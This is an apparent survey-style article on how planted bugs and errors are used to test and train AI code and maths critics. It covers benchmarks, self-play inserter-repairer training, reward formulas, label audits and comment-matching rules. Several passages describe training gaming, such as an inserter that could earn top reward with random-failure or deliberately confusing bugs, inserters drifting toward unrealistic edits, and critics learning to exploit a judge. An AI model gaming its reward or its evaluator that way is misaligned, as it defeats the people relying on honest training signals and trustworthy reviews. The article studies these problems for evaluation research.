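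Sonwane and colleagues had three models try to repair bugs from each source, using the same tools. For comparison, they also used SWE-bench Verified, which contains real bugs from public projects; R2E-Gym, which recreates bugs by undoing changes people made; and SWE-smith, which combines fixed rules with model-written alterations.

| Source of bugs | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-4o | Repaired by GPT-5 | Tokens per change | Files per change |
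|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 394 | 1.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% | 353 | 2.6 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 598 | 1.2 |
| BugInstruct (intended) | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% | 435 | 1.3 |
| FeatAdd (accidental) | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% | 4,376 | 4.2 |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The paper describes them as the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o repaired even fewer of the intended ones. These rates measure how hard the bugs are to fix once somebody has described the symptom. A critic has to notice the bug without a description, so the ranking could be different for critics.

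Sonwane and colleagues also had a model sort the bugs into ten types. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions. Most BugInstruct bugs fell into two types: stale or inconsistent stored data, and data that one part of a program changes while another is still using it. FeatAdd bugs were spread more evenly, in proportions similar to those in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench. The researchers take this as evidence that accidental bugs are more natural.

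I would put less weight on the contrast with BugInstruct than the paper does, because the BugInstruct prompt recommended bugs involving shared data and the agent mostly followed that advice. A prompt with broader suggestions might have produced a more even mix of intended bugs.

Some of the published examples also raise doubts about the sorting. In one, the agent had added a new module to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because its list of expected modules did not include the new one. In another, which the paper gives as an example of a bug in copying or modifying data, a test of colour contrast failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" In both cases, the test probably needs updating. A critic that found no fault with the code might be right, but a count based on failing tests would record a miss.

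The accidental bugs resemble real ones much more in type than in size. The average FeatAdd change has 4,376 tokens, about eleven times the average in SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half of the added lines are documentation and about half of the affected files are new, but that still leaves 207 lines of code per change, compared with 15 for BugInstruct. The changes are large partly because the prompt asked for complex edits. The comparison is also uneven, because SWE-bench records the change that fixed a bug, while a FeatAdd change contains a whole new feature with a bug in it. Code reviewers usually see the second kind, so FeatAdd's size may be less of a drawback for testing critics than it appears.

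The training results slightly favour accidental bugs. Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, after which it solved 49.9% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then added 1,200 repairs from one source at a time. Repairs of accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9%, or about ten more solved tasks. More R2E-Gym repairs raised it to 50.7% and more SWE-smith repairs to 50.5%, while repairs of intended bugs left it at 49.9%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

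### An agent with a free hand

The agent in *BuggyMLE* plants bugs without a list of suggested types. It explores a working machine-learning project and can alter any stage, from loading the data to scoring the results. The evaluator sets how many files, separate passages and lines the agent must change. An automatic check then runs the altered project, which must either crash or score worse than normal variation between runs would explain. If it does neither, the agent gets feedback and can try again, up to five times.

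When an agent has made twenty changes, a lower score doesn't show which of them caused the drop. A second agent finds out in two passes. It first undoes the changes, starting with those it expects to matter most, until the score returns to normal. It then applies each change on its own to the clean project.

Suppose the train function contains two of the planted bugs from the table, the division by `len(trips)` and the ending `max(count, 1)`, and the test data covers a day when only some trains ran. Undoing the first change restores the correct average. The second change has no effect on this data when applied alone, so the procedure would label it a decoy. But it is a real bug that would appear on a day when every train was cancelled. The label "decoy" means a change did no measurable harm on the data used, so a critic that objects to a decoy may be right. In the benchmark's initial pool,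 97 of 364 changes had no material effect on the final test score.

*BuggyMLE* also had Claude Opus 5 grade each change from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have made it by accident. The shares below cover the 222 different bugs in the benchmark's three easier levels.

| Grade | Typical change | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open sabotage, excused by a comment that invents a fact about the data or a software library | About 7% |
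| 2–3 | A familiar technique in the wrong place, such as shuffling the inputs without their labels | A little under half |
| 4–5 | An oversight that could easily occur in honest work | Nearly half |

One bug with a high grade was in a script for a neural network that has to be switched into training mode at the start of each round. The altered script switched it only once, before the first round, so some of the network's internal statistics stayed frozen for 44 of the 45 rounds. The script didn't crash, and it still contained the line that switches the mode.

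A machine-learning practitioner graded 30 randomly chosen bugs without seeing the model's grades. The practitioner found 27 plausible and put 27 in the same band as the model. That is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of a small sample, and a 95% interval for the share of plausible bugs runs from about 74% to 98%. The grades also measure whether each mistake could happen, not how often it does. A benchmark made up entirely of plausible bugs could still have far too many of a type that engineers rarely produce.

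The more realistic bugs were harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of those graded 4 or 5 for realism, compared with 27% to 28% of the others. All ten models that the study examined bug by bug did worst on the most realistic group. An evaluator who leaves crude sabotage in a test will probably overestimate how well a model handles honest mistakes.

### Comparing the inserters

The easiest differences to measure are the time and money needed to plant each error. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, on two sets of short programming problems. The tool took about 2.4 seconds per mutant, but 54 seconds on one set and 42 on the other for each mutant that the study verified as a success, which implies that only about one in twenty succeeded. Language models took 7 to 12 times as long per mutant, but less time per verified success.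 BugFarm's mutants cost an average of $0.0004 each. The evidence for people is only indirect. Participants in the BugFarm study spent 290 hours on 900 judgments of whether a mutant was a bug, or about 19 minutes per judgment. Planting and describing a subtle bug probably takes at least that long.

Models also produce more unusable errors that have to be filtered out. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), every mutant from the rule-based tool PIT compiled, as did 97.6% of those from Major, another rule-based tool. Neither tool produced duplicates. The best method based on a language model had a compile rate of 77.6%, and such methods produced duplicates noticeably often.

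Different inserters produce different bugs. Only 7.6% of BugFarm's bugs were identical to one of LEAM's, and 4.0% to one of μBERT's, so combining tools gives an evaluator more variety. A group of people would probably produce a wider range of bugs than a single prompted model, but OpenAI's experience suggests this doesn't hold for people with a narrow goal. Its contractors inserted many types of error only rarely. No study has measured the variety of bugs that people and models insert into the same programs.

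The best-controlled comparison of subtlety is between rule-made mutants and bugs that models wrote by accident. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of the same hardware designs missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs and 9 of 504 mutants. It is unknown whether people plant subtler bugs than models do. OpenAI's contractors had to plant bugs that a critic missed, and a model facing the same requirement might do as well or better.

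The severity of planted bugs depends heavily on how they are filtered. BugPilot kept only changes that made a test fail, and *BuggyMLE* required a crash or a marked fall in the score, so both exclude many mild errors, whoever makes them. The severe bugs planted by OpenAI's contractors don't show that people generally plant more severe bugs than models do.

Errors planted by people, rules and models may differ most in the domain knowledge they draw on, but this is also where the differences have been measured least. A fixed rule contains no knowledge of subjects such as railways or neural networks. A person can draw on years of work, but only in the fields they know. The better bugs in *BuggyMLE* suggest that models can use specialist knowledge too. One shifted a set of labels by one place, which left the project's own validation score at 0.953 while its score on the hidden test data fell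 to 0.017. Nobody has asked specialists to plant bugs in the same projects, so it is unknown whether theirs would be harder to find.

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing bugs from people and models. It starts with 3,043 faulty programs that people submitted to programming contests, and 1,361 corrected versions. GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each added one bug to every program, producing versions with a human bug, a model's bug or both. The automatic check covered only syntax and compilation, so some of the additions may be harmless. In a small trial on 135 programs, a model repaired programs with bugs from one source more often than programs with bugs from both.

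The human bugs in *Tricky²* are natural errors, however, and the trial tested repair. So far no study has had people and models plant errors in the same code and then scored the same critic on both sets. To be informative, it would have to give every inserter the same instructions and filter all the results the same way, because BugPilot's prompt and MegaBugFix's thresholds each affected which bugs came out.

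## What happens when a model is trained to insert errors?

The model inserters described so far were not trained on the results of their bugs. OpenAI's contractors adapted their bugs to a critic, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to do the same. Several groups have since trained inserters through self-play. One model inserts a bug into working code, another model (or the same one in a second role) tries to repair it, and both learn from the result. The inserter is rewarded for valid bugs that are neither trivial nor impossible to repair, so it has to find harder bugs as the repairer improves.

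Most of these systems train repairers, not critics. A repairer starts with a program known to be broken and usually sees which tests failed, whereas some of the code a critic reads is correct, so training on repair alone never penalizes false alarms. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how an inserter's bugs change during training than about how a critic would change.

### The inserter's reward

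*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained an open 7-billion-parameter coding model both to insert bugs and to repair them, using 900 short Python tasks, each with instructions, tests and a correct solution. To insert bugs, the model receives the correct solution and returns a version with one or a few subtle bugs. This version is valid if it still runs and fails at least one test. To repair it, the model receives the instructions, the buggy program and the test output, and makes four separate attempts at a corrected program. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

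The inserter's reward depends on the fix rate, the share of the four attempts that succeed.

| Outcome | Fix rate | Inserter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't run, or passes every test | None | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds | 0 | −0.2 |
| One, two or three attempts succeed | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | 1 |
| All four attempts succeed | 1 | −0.2 |

The full formula also gives a reward of 0 for any other fix rate, but with four attempts there aren't any.

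Suppose the inserter changes the train function to divide by `len(trips)`, and one of the tests includes a cancelled train. If the repairer restores `count` in three of its four attempts, the fix rate is 0.75 and the inserter gets a reward of 1. Later in training, the repairer may succeed all four times, and the reward for the same bug drops to −0.2. But if none of the tests includes a cancelled train, the reward is −1 from the start, the same as for a program that doesn't run. The inserter is therefore trained to avoid bugs that the tests miss, which are the ones a programmer most needs a reviewer to catch.

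Four attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the repairer fixes a bug half the time, the chance of a mixed result is 87.5% and the inserter's expected reward is 0.85. If it fixes the bug 90% of the time, these fall to 34% and 0.21. On average, the inserter earns the most from bugs that the repairer fixes about half the time, even though one, two and three successes earn the same reward in the table.

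### Broken code and realistic bugs

Tests can show that an edit broke the program, but not that anyone would make that edit by mistake. The inserter could add a line to the train function that increases the total by one minute whenever the list contains exactly three trains. If a test uses three trains and the repairer removes the line in two attempts out of four, the inserter earns 1, the same as it would for a common programming mistake. Because the reward doesn't favour realistic bugs, training will produce more strange edits if they are an easier way to reach the right difficulty.

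To find out whether this happened, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which holds the programming tasks and tests fixed and varies only the source of the bug. Each of the 127 tasks in the main test set comes in four broken versions:

- For the "human" version, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution. The instructions encouraged realistic mistakes, such as a wrong constant or a missing edge case.
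- For the "human-edited" version, GPT-5-mini tried to solve the task and failed, and annotators then edited its program while keeping it wrong.
- The last two versions are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, two open models that were simply trying to solve the task.

BugSourceBench's labels are a little misleading. The "human" bugs are planted errors, much like OpenAI's tampering, while the two sets of unedited model errors are natural, because they came from attempts to write correct code. The benchmark contains no natural errors made by people.

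During plain self-play, both roles got better at what they were rewarded for. A frozen repairer did worse on the inserter's later bugs than on its earlier ones, and a repairer in training got steadily better at fixing bugs from a frozen inserter. But on BugSourceBench, repair improved at first and then got worse, especially for bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues attribute this to drift, in which the inserter's bugs became less realistic and the repairer adapted to them. Giving the two roles separate weights didn't prevent it.

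It is less clear how much damage the drift did. The training curves show the decline, but in the main results plain self-play still raised the repair rate on the "human" bugs from 58.3% to 63.7%. In another comparison, between shared and separate weights, the rate after plain self-play was only 31.7%. The researchers used a validation set to choose which saved models to report, so the higher figure may come from a model saved before the decline, but this is a guess. With a different starting model, self-play lowered the rate from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of about one task.

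*ATGen* (2025), which trains a model to write tests that expose bugs, warns of a similar problem. Programs with engineered bugs are easy to produce, but they could teach the model to look for artificial flaws.

### Anchoring the inserter to reference bugs

Choi and colleagues' remedy, anchored self-play, uses a reference set of 900 bugs drawn equally from the four BugSourceBench sources, on tasks that are not in the test set. The repairer sometimes gets a reference bug to fix instead of one from the inserter, and the inserter gets a bonus for bugs that resemble the reference set.

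To measure resemblance, an embedding model turns each edit into a list of numbers, such that similar edits get similar lists. A program compares a new bug with its five nearest neighbours in the reference set and converts the result into a similarity between 0 and 1. The reward for a valid bug then becomes:

reward = original reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

The bonus also has a cap. If a bug has a similarity of 0.7 and the recent average is 0.6, the bonus is 0.02. Even a bonus this small, next to a reward of 1, can affect training, because the training method compares four bugs made from the same program and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all four earn 1 for difficulty, only the similarity bonus separates them, and the inserter learns to prefer the one that most resembles the reference set.

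The percentages below are the shares of bugs repaired at the first attempt.

| Bug source | Planted or natural | Before training | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | Planted | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| "Human-edited" | Natural error, then edited | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Natural | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Natural | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
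| Average | | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Anchoring raised the final average score by 7 percentage points over plain self-play. About three quarters of that gain came from the two sets of natural model errors. The gain on "human" bugs was only 1.3 points, or fewer than two tasks, even though Choi and colleagues describe the drift mainly as a loss on human-authored bugs.

The anchored system had an advantage because its reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test. That can't fully explain its result, because plain self-play with reference bugs mixed into the repairer's training reached only 29.5%. The similarity bonus alone gave 30.9%, and the two together gave 36.1%. The improvement was smaller on DebugBench, the collection of bugs planted by GPT-4, which was not a reference source. On DebugBench, anchored self-play repaired 60.3%, plain self-play 58.7% and the untrained model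 55.0%.

The choice of reference bugs also matters. With only "human" references, the repairer fixed 67.5% of "human" bugs, the highest rate of any version, but only 11% to 12% of the models' errors. Anchoring an inserter to tampered code would presumably produce more convincing tampered code.

Restricting the inserter to rule-based edits, so that it could choose only where to apply them, worked much worse than anchoring. The repairer averaged about 23%, slightly below the untrained model.

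BugSourceBench also shows how much the source of a bug affects how hard it is to repair, even for far stronger models. Given the test output, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet repaired 81.1% of the "human" bugs but only 44.9% of each set of natural model errors. Without the test output, it repaired 76.4% of the "human" bugs but only 15.7% and 13.4% of the two sets of model errors. This is probably because an annotator's edits leave most of a correct solution in place, so the surrounding code indicates what the broken line should do. A model's failed attempt may come from misunderstanding the task, in which case only the tests reveal what the program should have done. Sonnet could solve only 48% of the tasks from scratch, which fits this explanation.

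### Self-play in whole projects

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied self-play to complete software projects. Their inserter is an agent that explores a project, works out how to run its tests and plants a bug across several files. It then weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. The repairer receives the missing tests as a description of what the code should do. Before the repairer starts, an automatic check restores each altered file in turn and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This prevents the inserter from padding a bug with irrelevant changes.

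The reward pays more for harder bugs. The repairer makes eight attempts, and if some but not all of them succeed, the inserter receives:

reward = 1 − 1.8 × share of attempts that succeed

The inserter's reward is 0.775 if one of eight attempts succeeds, 0.1 if four do and −0.575 if seven do. The reward is −0.8 if none or all succeed, and −1 if the bug is invalid. Because eight attempts can't reliably distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one, the inserter does best by aiming for a success rate of about 20%.

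This reward did not make up for a vague prompt. When Wei and colleagues only asked the inserter for bugs, it made superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the repairer learned less from these than from any other type they tried. They got better results by telling the inserter to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. They got the best results by alternating this instruction with one to undo selected changes from the project's history, which can bring back real bugs that programmers had fixed.

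They also turned failed repairs into new tasks. If the repairer leaves the project broken in a different way, it may have to fix the result next. Like the accidental bugs in BugPilot, these tasks contain errors that a model made while trying to do the work properly.

With these methods, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of real software problems. It outscored the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests from people. But the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded the inserter only for valid bugs, ignoring how often the repairer succeeded. They suspect that the inserter can't learn enough about what made a bug hard from one noisy number. In this system, the instructions and the real code seem to have contributed more to producing useful bugs than the reward for difficulty did.

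Wei and colleagues also explain how a very capable inserter could earn the highest reward without teaching the repairer anything. It could plant a fault that makes the program fail at random, at the rate that maximises its reward, and make the code too confusing to repair. A less extreme inserter could find one type of problem whose difficulty is easy to adjust, such as ever longer multiplications in arithmetic, and produce nothing else. Every problem would be valid and suitably hard, but the repairer would practise only one skill. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bugs on large amounts of varied real code and keeping the inserter close to its original instructions. These measures limit self-play, whereas Choi and colleagues use examples to correct its direction.

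### Rewarding bugs that are useful for training

A repairer can learn nothing from many of the bugs that pass the tests for validity. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of plain self-play in which a 30-billion-parameter model made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three. The training method relies on differences between attempts at the same task, so the model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs, which were 79.4% of the total.

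Liang and colleagues added a second model, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 apparently hopeless bugs at least once in four attempts. The inserter now receives a reward of 1 if its bug is useful in either of two ways. In the first, the repairer fails every time and the teacher succeeds at least twice, so the repairer can imitate the teacher. In the second, the repairer has mixed results and the teacher does better.

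Two bugs planted in React Redux, a JavaScript library, show how the new reward differs from the earlier one. An untrained version of the inserter planted the first bug, and the trained version planted the second. The repairer fixed each bug in two of four attempts, so Choi and colleagues' formula would give both a reward of 1. The teacher fixed the first only once and the second every time. Under the new rule, only the second earns a reward, because there is no sign of a better way to approach the first.

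Training made this inserter's bugs easier overall. The share that the repairer fixed in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the share that the teacher fixed in all four rose from 39.1% to 60.0%, although these percentages appear to be based on only about two dozen bugs from each inserter. Training an inserter therefore doesn't always make its bugs harder and stranger, and the result depends heavily on what is rewarded.

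After two further rounds of training, the repairer solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7% originally. Plain self-play reached 29.1%, and self-play with teacher demonstrations but the older inserter reward reached 29.9%. The new reward measures whether a bug helps training. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the bugs had become more realistic, so an evaluator who wants to score a critic could not assume that they had.

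### Critics trained against a learned inserter

A few systems do train something close to a critic in this way. The earliest for code is BugLab, from *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021). Its inserter chooses from a fixed set of small edits, such as swapping two arguments or using the wrong variable. Its detector reads a function and either locates the bug and proposes a repair or reports that there is no bug. Unlike the repairers above, the detector also trains on correct code.

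The best version of the detector located and repaired 70.3% of randomly inserted bugs but only 26.4% of real ones, even though the researchers had selected real bugs that matched the same set of edits. Swapped arguments were about twice as common among the learned inserter's bugs as among the real ones, and wrong comparisons were less than half as common. Allamanis and colleagues concluded that the inserter produced "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic bugs". They were still better for training than random bugs. Without an extra step that added harmless variations to the code, the detector repaired 24.2% of real bugs when trained on the learned inserter's bugs and 21.2% when trained on random ones. The two versions performed almost equally well on random bugs.

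False alarms were the larger problem. Of 1,000 warnings about popular Python packages, only 19 pointed to real bugs. Some of the inserter's edits had no effect on the program, and these may have trained the detector to flag harmless code.

With language models, this kind of training has gone further in mathematics. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a verifier against a "sneaky prover" that wrote convincing but subtly wrong solutions. The verifier scores solutions but doesn't identify their errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic that writes short critiques. Its opponent, the inserter, changes one correct step in a model's solution into a wrong one. Another model checks that the change is harmful by trying to finish the solution several times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error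 only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and all the attempts from the altered step fail. The critic then gains a point and the inserter loses one if the critic rejects the altered step, but the inserter wins if the critic accepts it.

On ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which people have marked the errors, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. The second round helped only when the inserter and the critic were reasonably well matched. Chen and colleagues first used the newest critic, which lost to the inserter 13.2% of the time, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. When they used the older critic, which lost 32.5% of the time, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

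On DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions, training against a learned inserter also raised the critic's average accuracy, because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps. But the share of steps with natural errors that it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. A test made only of planted errors would have shown only the drop in recall.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a security reviewer together with a model that learned to insert errors into code. The reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on unfamiliar applications, where guessing would give 50%.

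No published work appears to have trained a general code critic like CriticGPT against a model that is itself trained to insert bugs. One obstacle is that self-play needs a quick and reliable way to decide who won. Tests can settle this for a repair, and a yes-or-no verdict on a mathematical step is easy to check against the record of inserted errors. But a prose comment needs a judge, and both the inserter and the critic would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

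## How do you check that a planted error is real and that the critic found it?

To score a critic on planted errors, someone has to decide whether each edit really broke the work and whether any of the critic's comments describes the resulting error. A mistake in either decision changes the critic's score.

### Edits that change nothing

The function below returns the longest delay in a non-empty list of whole minutes.

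```python
def longest_delay(delays):
    longest = delays[0]
    for d in delays[1:]:
        if d > longest:        # the mutant has: if d >= longest
            longest = d
    return longest
```

The mutant differs from the original only when two delays are equal, and then it replaces a number with an equal number. Both versions produce the same output for every input, so the mutant is equivalent.

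A programmer can settle this case in a minute. To see why no procedure can settle every case, consider a function that starts with a search:

```python
def answer():
    search()
    return 1                   # the mutant has: return 2
```

Suppose `search` looks for a counterexample to an unproved statement about whole numbers and stops only when it finds one. If it never stops, neither version returns anything, so the two are equivalent. If it does stop, they differ. A tool that recognized every equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that detecting equivalent mutants has been known to be undecidable for over three decades.

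Tools can still recognize many equivalent mutants, and how many remain depends on the tool or model that planted the bugs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* found lower rates, 2.0% for the rule-based tool Major and 3.1% for GPT-4o. If 10% of the "bugs" in a test were equivalent mutants, a perfect critic would score 90%.

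### Tests, originals and reversals

The usual evidence that a planted bug is real is a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version. If the test fails on both, it may be broken, or the original may contain a natural error. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted 1,300 bugs in Java projects, all in code that an existing test runs. They rejected an edit if it changed only formatting or test files, if it didn't match the requested type of bug, or if the test didn't pass before the edit and fail after it. About 63% of the attempts survived the whole process.

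An edited program, or mutant, that passes every test may still have a bug, because the tests may be weak. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* held back a second set of tests, 80 times as large as the ordinary set for one group of problems and 35 times as large for the other. It counted a mutant as a verified bug if the mutant passed the ordinary tests and failed at least one of the held-back tests. When language models could see the ordinary tests and had to evade them, 87.7% of their mutants were verified bugs on the first group and 79.1% on the second. A mutant that passes both sets may or may not have a bug, so it is safer to leave it out of a recall test.

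A failing test can mislead too, if it reaches the fault in a way the program never does. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs that coding agents report, has instructions for confirming them that allow only low confidence if the demonstration had to replace parts of the program with stand-ins or call private functions directly. In the train function, the ending `max(count, 1)` does harm only if another part of the program can pass in a list of trips in which no train ran.

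Evaluators can also undo planted changes or apply them one at a time, as *BuggyMLE* does. Reversing all the changes restored the original score in each of its 22 projects, to within 0.007%. At the hardest level, 1,042 of 1,068 changes lowered the test score or crashed the program when applied alone. These checks prove that a change does harm, but not that a careful reader could have predicted it. Some of the most realistic bugs in *BuggyMLE* are modelling choices that look reasonable but happen to lower the score on one dataset, so a critic that can't run the code has little reason to object to them.

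Most mathematical solutions come with no tests that could confirm a planted error is real. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and asked three models whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek's V4-Flash accepted 93% of the solutions both before and after the change, Qwen3.6 accepted 98% both times, and R1-distill, an older model, went from 90% to 92%. The models appear to have missed almost all of the changes. But the researchers didn't check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps, and a wrong figure in a side remark does less damage than one in the main derivation. Some of the acceptances may therefore have been reasonable, and reading a sample of the edits would have shown roughly how many.

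### Six faulty labels

*RTLReviewBench* (November 2026) shows how much a few wrong labels can matter. It has 120 pairs of hardware modules, each with a correct and a flawed version of the same module, which the critic sees separately. Most of the flaws are natural errors by language models, and 17 are faults that engineers planted. For both kinds, the correct version had to pass a test in a simulator and the flawed version had to fail it. Twelve models reviewed every module, and they missed the flaw in 118 of 1,440 reviews of flawed modules.

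After the models had run, an audit examined the supposedly flawed modules whose output had differed only slightly from the expected output. It found six with no logical fault. Three of them had the same logic as the correct version but contained an explicit delay, which the simulator applied, so the output lagged behind the test's very fast clock. The other three differed only at the start of the simulation. In one, the simulator skipped an update at time zero, which caused 2 mismatches in 100 comparisons. All twelve models had called that module correct.

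These six pairs were 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Leaving them out lowers the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The faulty labels had also created a false pattern. Most of the models had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from the three modules with delays. On that generator's other seven modules, nine of the twelve models missed nothing. Bad labels distort the scores of good critics the most, because good critics miss few real bugs but are marked as missing nearly every false one.

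The label "correct" can also be wrong. In one of the remaining pairs, all twelve models rejected the module labeled correct. They had read the specification properly, because one entry in its table of outputs contradicted the module and the test had not caught the difference. When every critic disagrees with a label, the label is worth checking. But an evaluator who rechecks only the items that critics got "wrong" will find the label errors that lowered their scores and miss the ones that raised them. A formal proof of equivalence would reduce this bias, and *RTLReviewBench* acknowledges that its manual audit was narrower than that.

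### Clues that give the error away

Even a genuine planted error makes a poor test if the critic can spot it without understanding the work. Comments are the most obvious clues. *RTLReviewBench* excluded six candidate items because the specification contained a hint, and two because a comment in the correct version marked the correct line. The agent that planted bugs for *BuggyMLE* often added a comment to justify its change. A long comment defending one odd setting may draw the critic's attention to it or persuade the critic that it is fine. Deleting the comments from both versions would prevent both effects but make the code less like what reviewers normally see.

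Style is harder to inspect, so evaluators test it with blind comparisons. Qi and colleagues took 700 of their planted bugs and matched each with a historical bug of similar size from the same project. Two models saw each pair without labels and chose the change that looked more realistic. They picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To check that the models could recognize artificial edits, the researchers added needless helper functions or unnatural comments to 100 of the planted bugs. The models then chose correctly 92% and 84.5% of the time.

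This is good evidence against crude clues but weaker evidence against subtle ones. The models saw only the changed code, and matching the bugs by size removed size as a clue. When a model labelled the same change several times, two of its answers agreed only about 60% of the time. Unlike OpenAI's tampering classifiers, neither model had been trained on examples, and a trained classifier might find a pattern these models missed.

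The evaluator can test whether a successful classifier has recognized the bugs or only the inserter's habits by having the same inserter make harmless edits to other copies. A critic that reacts to traces of editing will object to those copies too.

A critic may also find a planted error just by recognizing what changed from an original it has memorized. Of the 114 pairs left in *RTLReviewBench*, 97 use public designs that may have been in the models' training data. The models did score higher on these designs than on the 17 newer ones, but the newer ones are also longer, which could explain the gap.

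You can test for memory by rewriting the code without changing its behaviour and checking whether the critic finds fewer of the planted bugs. Qi and colleagues applied up to ten such rewrites to their planted bugs. For one type of bug, their best agent wrote a test that exposed the bug 80% of the time after one rewrite and 59% after ten. But the average change had also grown from 65 lines to 244, so the code may just have been harder to follow. Renaming the variables and functions would be a cleaner test of memory.

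An edit can also contradict passages that the inserter left unchanged. Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the final answer of each solution with a wrong number, and V4-Flash accepted 18% of the solutions while Qwen3.6 accepted 34%. When the researchers put the same wrong number everywhere the answer appeared, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%, although the solutions now contained more errors. These two models had partly been relying on the mismatch between the last line and the text above it. R1-distill's acceptance rate fell from 71% to 62%. Someone who miscalculates will usually carry the wrong number forward, so a planted error that appears in only one place may be unrealistically easy to catch.

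A useful check is to run the critic on the unaltered original as well. If the critic makes the same comment on both versions, the comment can't be about the planted error.

### Matching a comment to the error

Matching comments to errors by location takes the least work. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, counts a comment as a catch if it names the right file, points within five lines of the known problem and has a compatible type, such as "bug" for a "logic" error. This rule and a similar one for clear misses settle about 70% of cases. A model judges the rest and can award half a point for a partial match.

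Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, scored reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors by matching comments to errors on both location and shared keywords. Each comment could count towards only one error, which prevents a long, vague comment from being credited with finding several errors. Keyword matching can still miss valid comments, because reviewers can describe the same defect in very different words. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared scoring methods with human judgements and found that measures based on word overlap undercount valid comments.

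The choice of rule can change recall a lot. Suppose we plant a bug in the train function by changing line 10, its last line, to divide by `len(trips)`. A critic then reviews the function four times and writes one comment each time.

| Comment | Any complaint counts | Within five lines | Names the symptom | Names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 10: "Divides by zero if every train was cancelled." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
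| Line 1: "The average is too low on days with cancellations." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Line 7: "Skipping cancelled trains makes the average too low." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line 10: "Divides by all trips, even cancelled ones, so the average is too low." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Recall** | **100%** | **75%** | **75%** | **25%** |

The two middle rules give the same recall but accept different comments. The location rule accepts the false alarm about division by zero, while the symptom rule accepts a comment that could lead a programmer to delete the correct check for cancelled trains. Giving half a point each to the second and third comments would raise the strictest figure from 25% to 50%. For most purposes, a sensible test is whether a programmer who acted on the comment would remove the planted bug. The fourth comment clearly passes that test, and the second might, since it would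 at least send the programmer looking for the right thing.

Real critics can also identify a bug's symptom but get its type wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o's explanations of faulty programs from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a program would give the wrong output but attributed it to missing logic, when the program had actually misused a value. Requiring the critic to match the type can be unfair, because programmers could reasonably disagree about how to classify some bugs.

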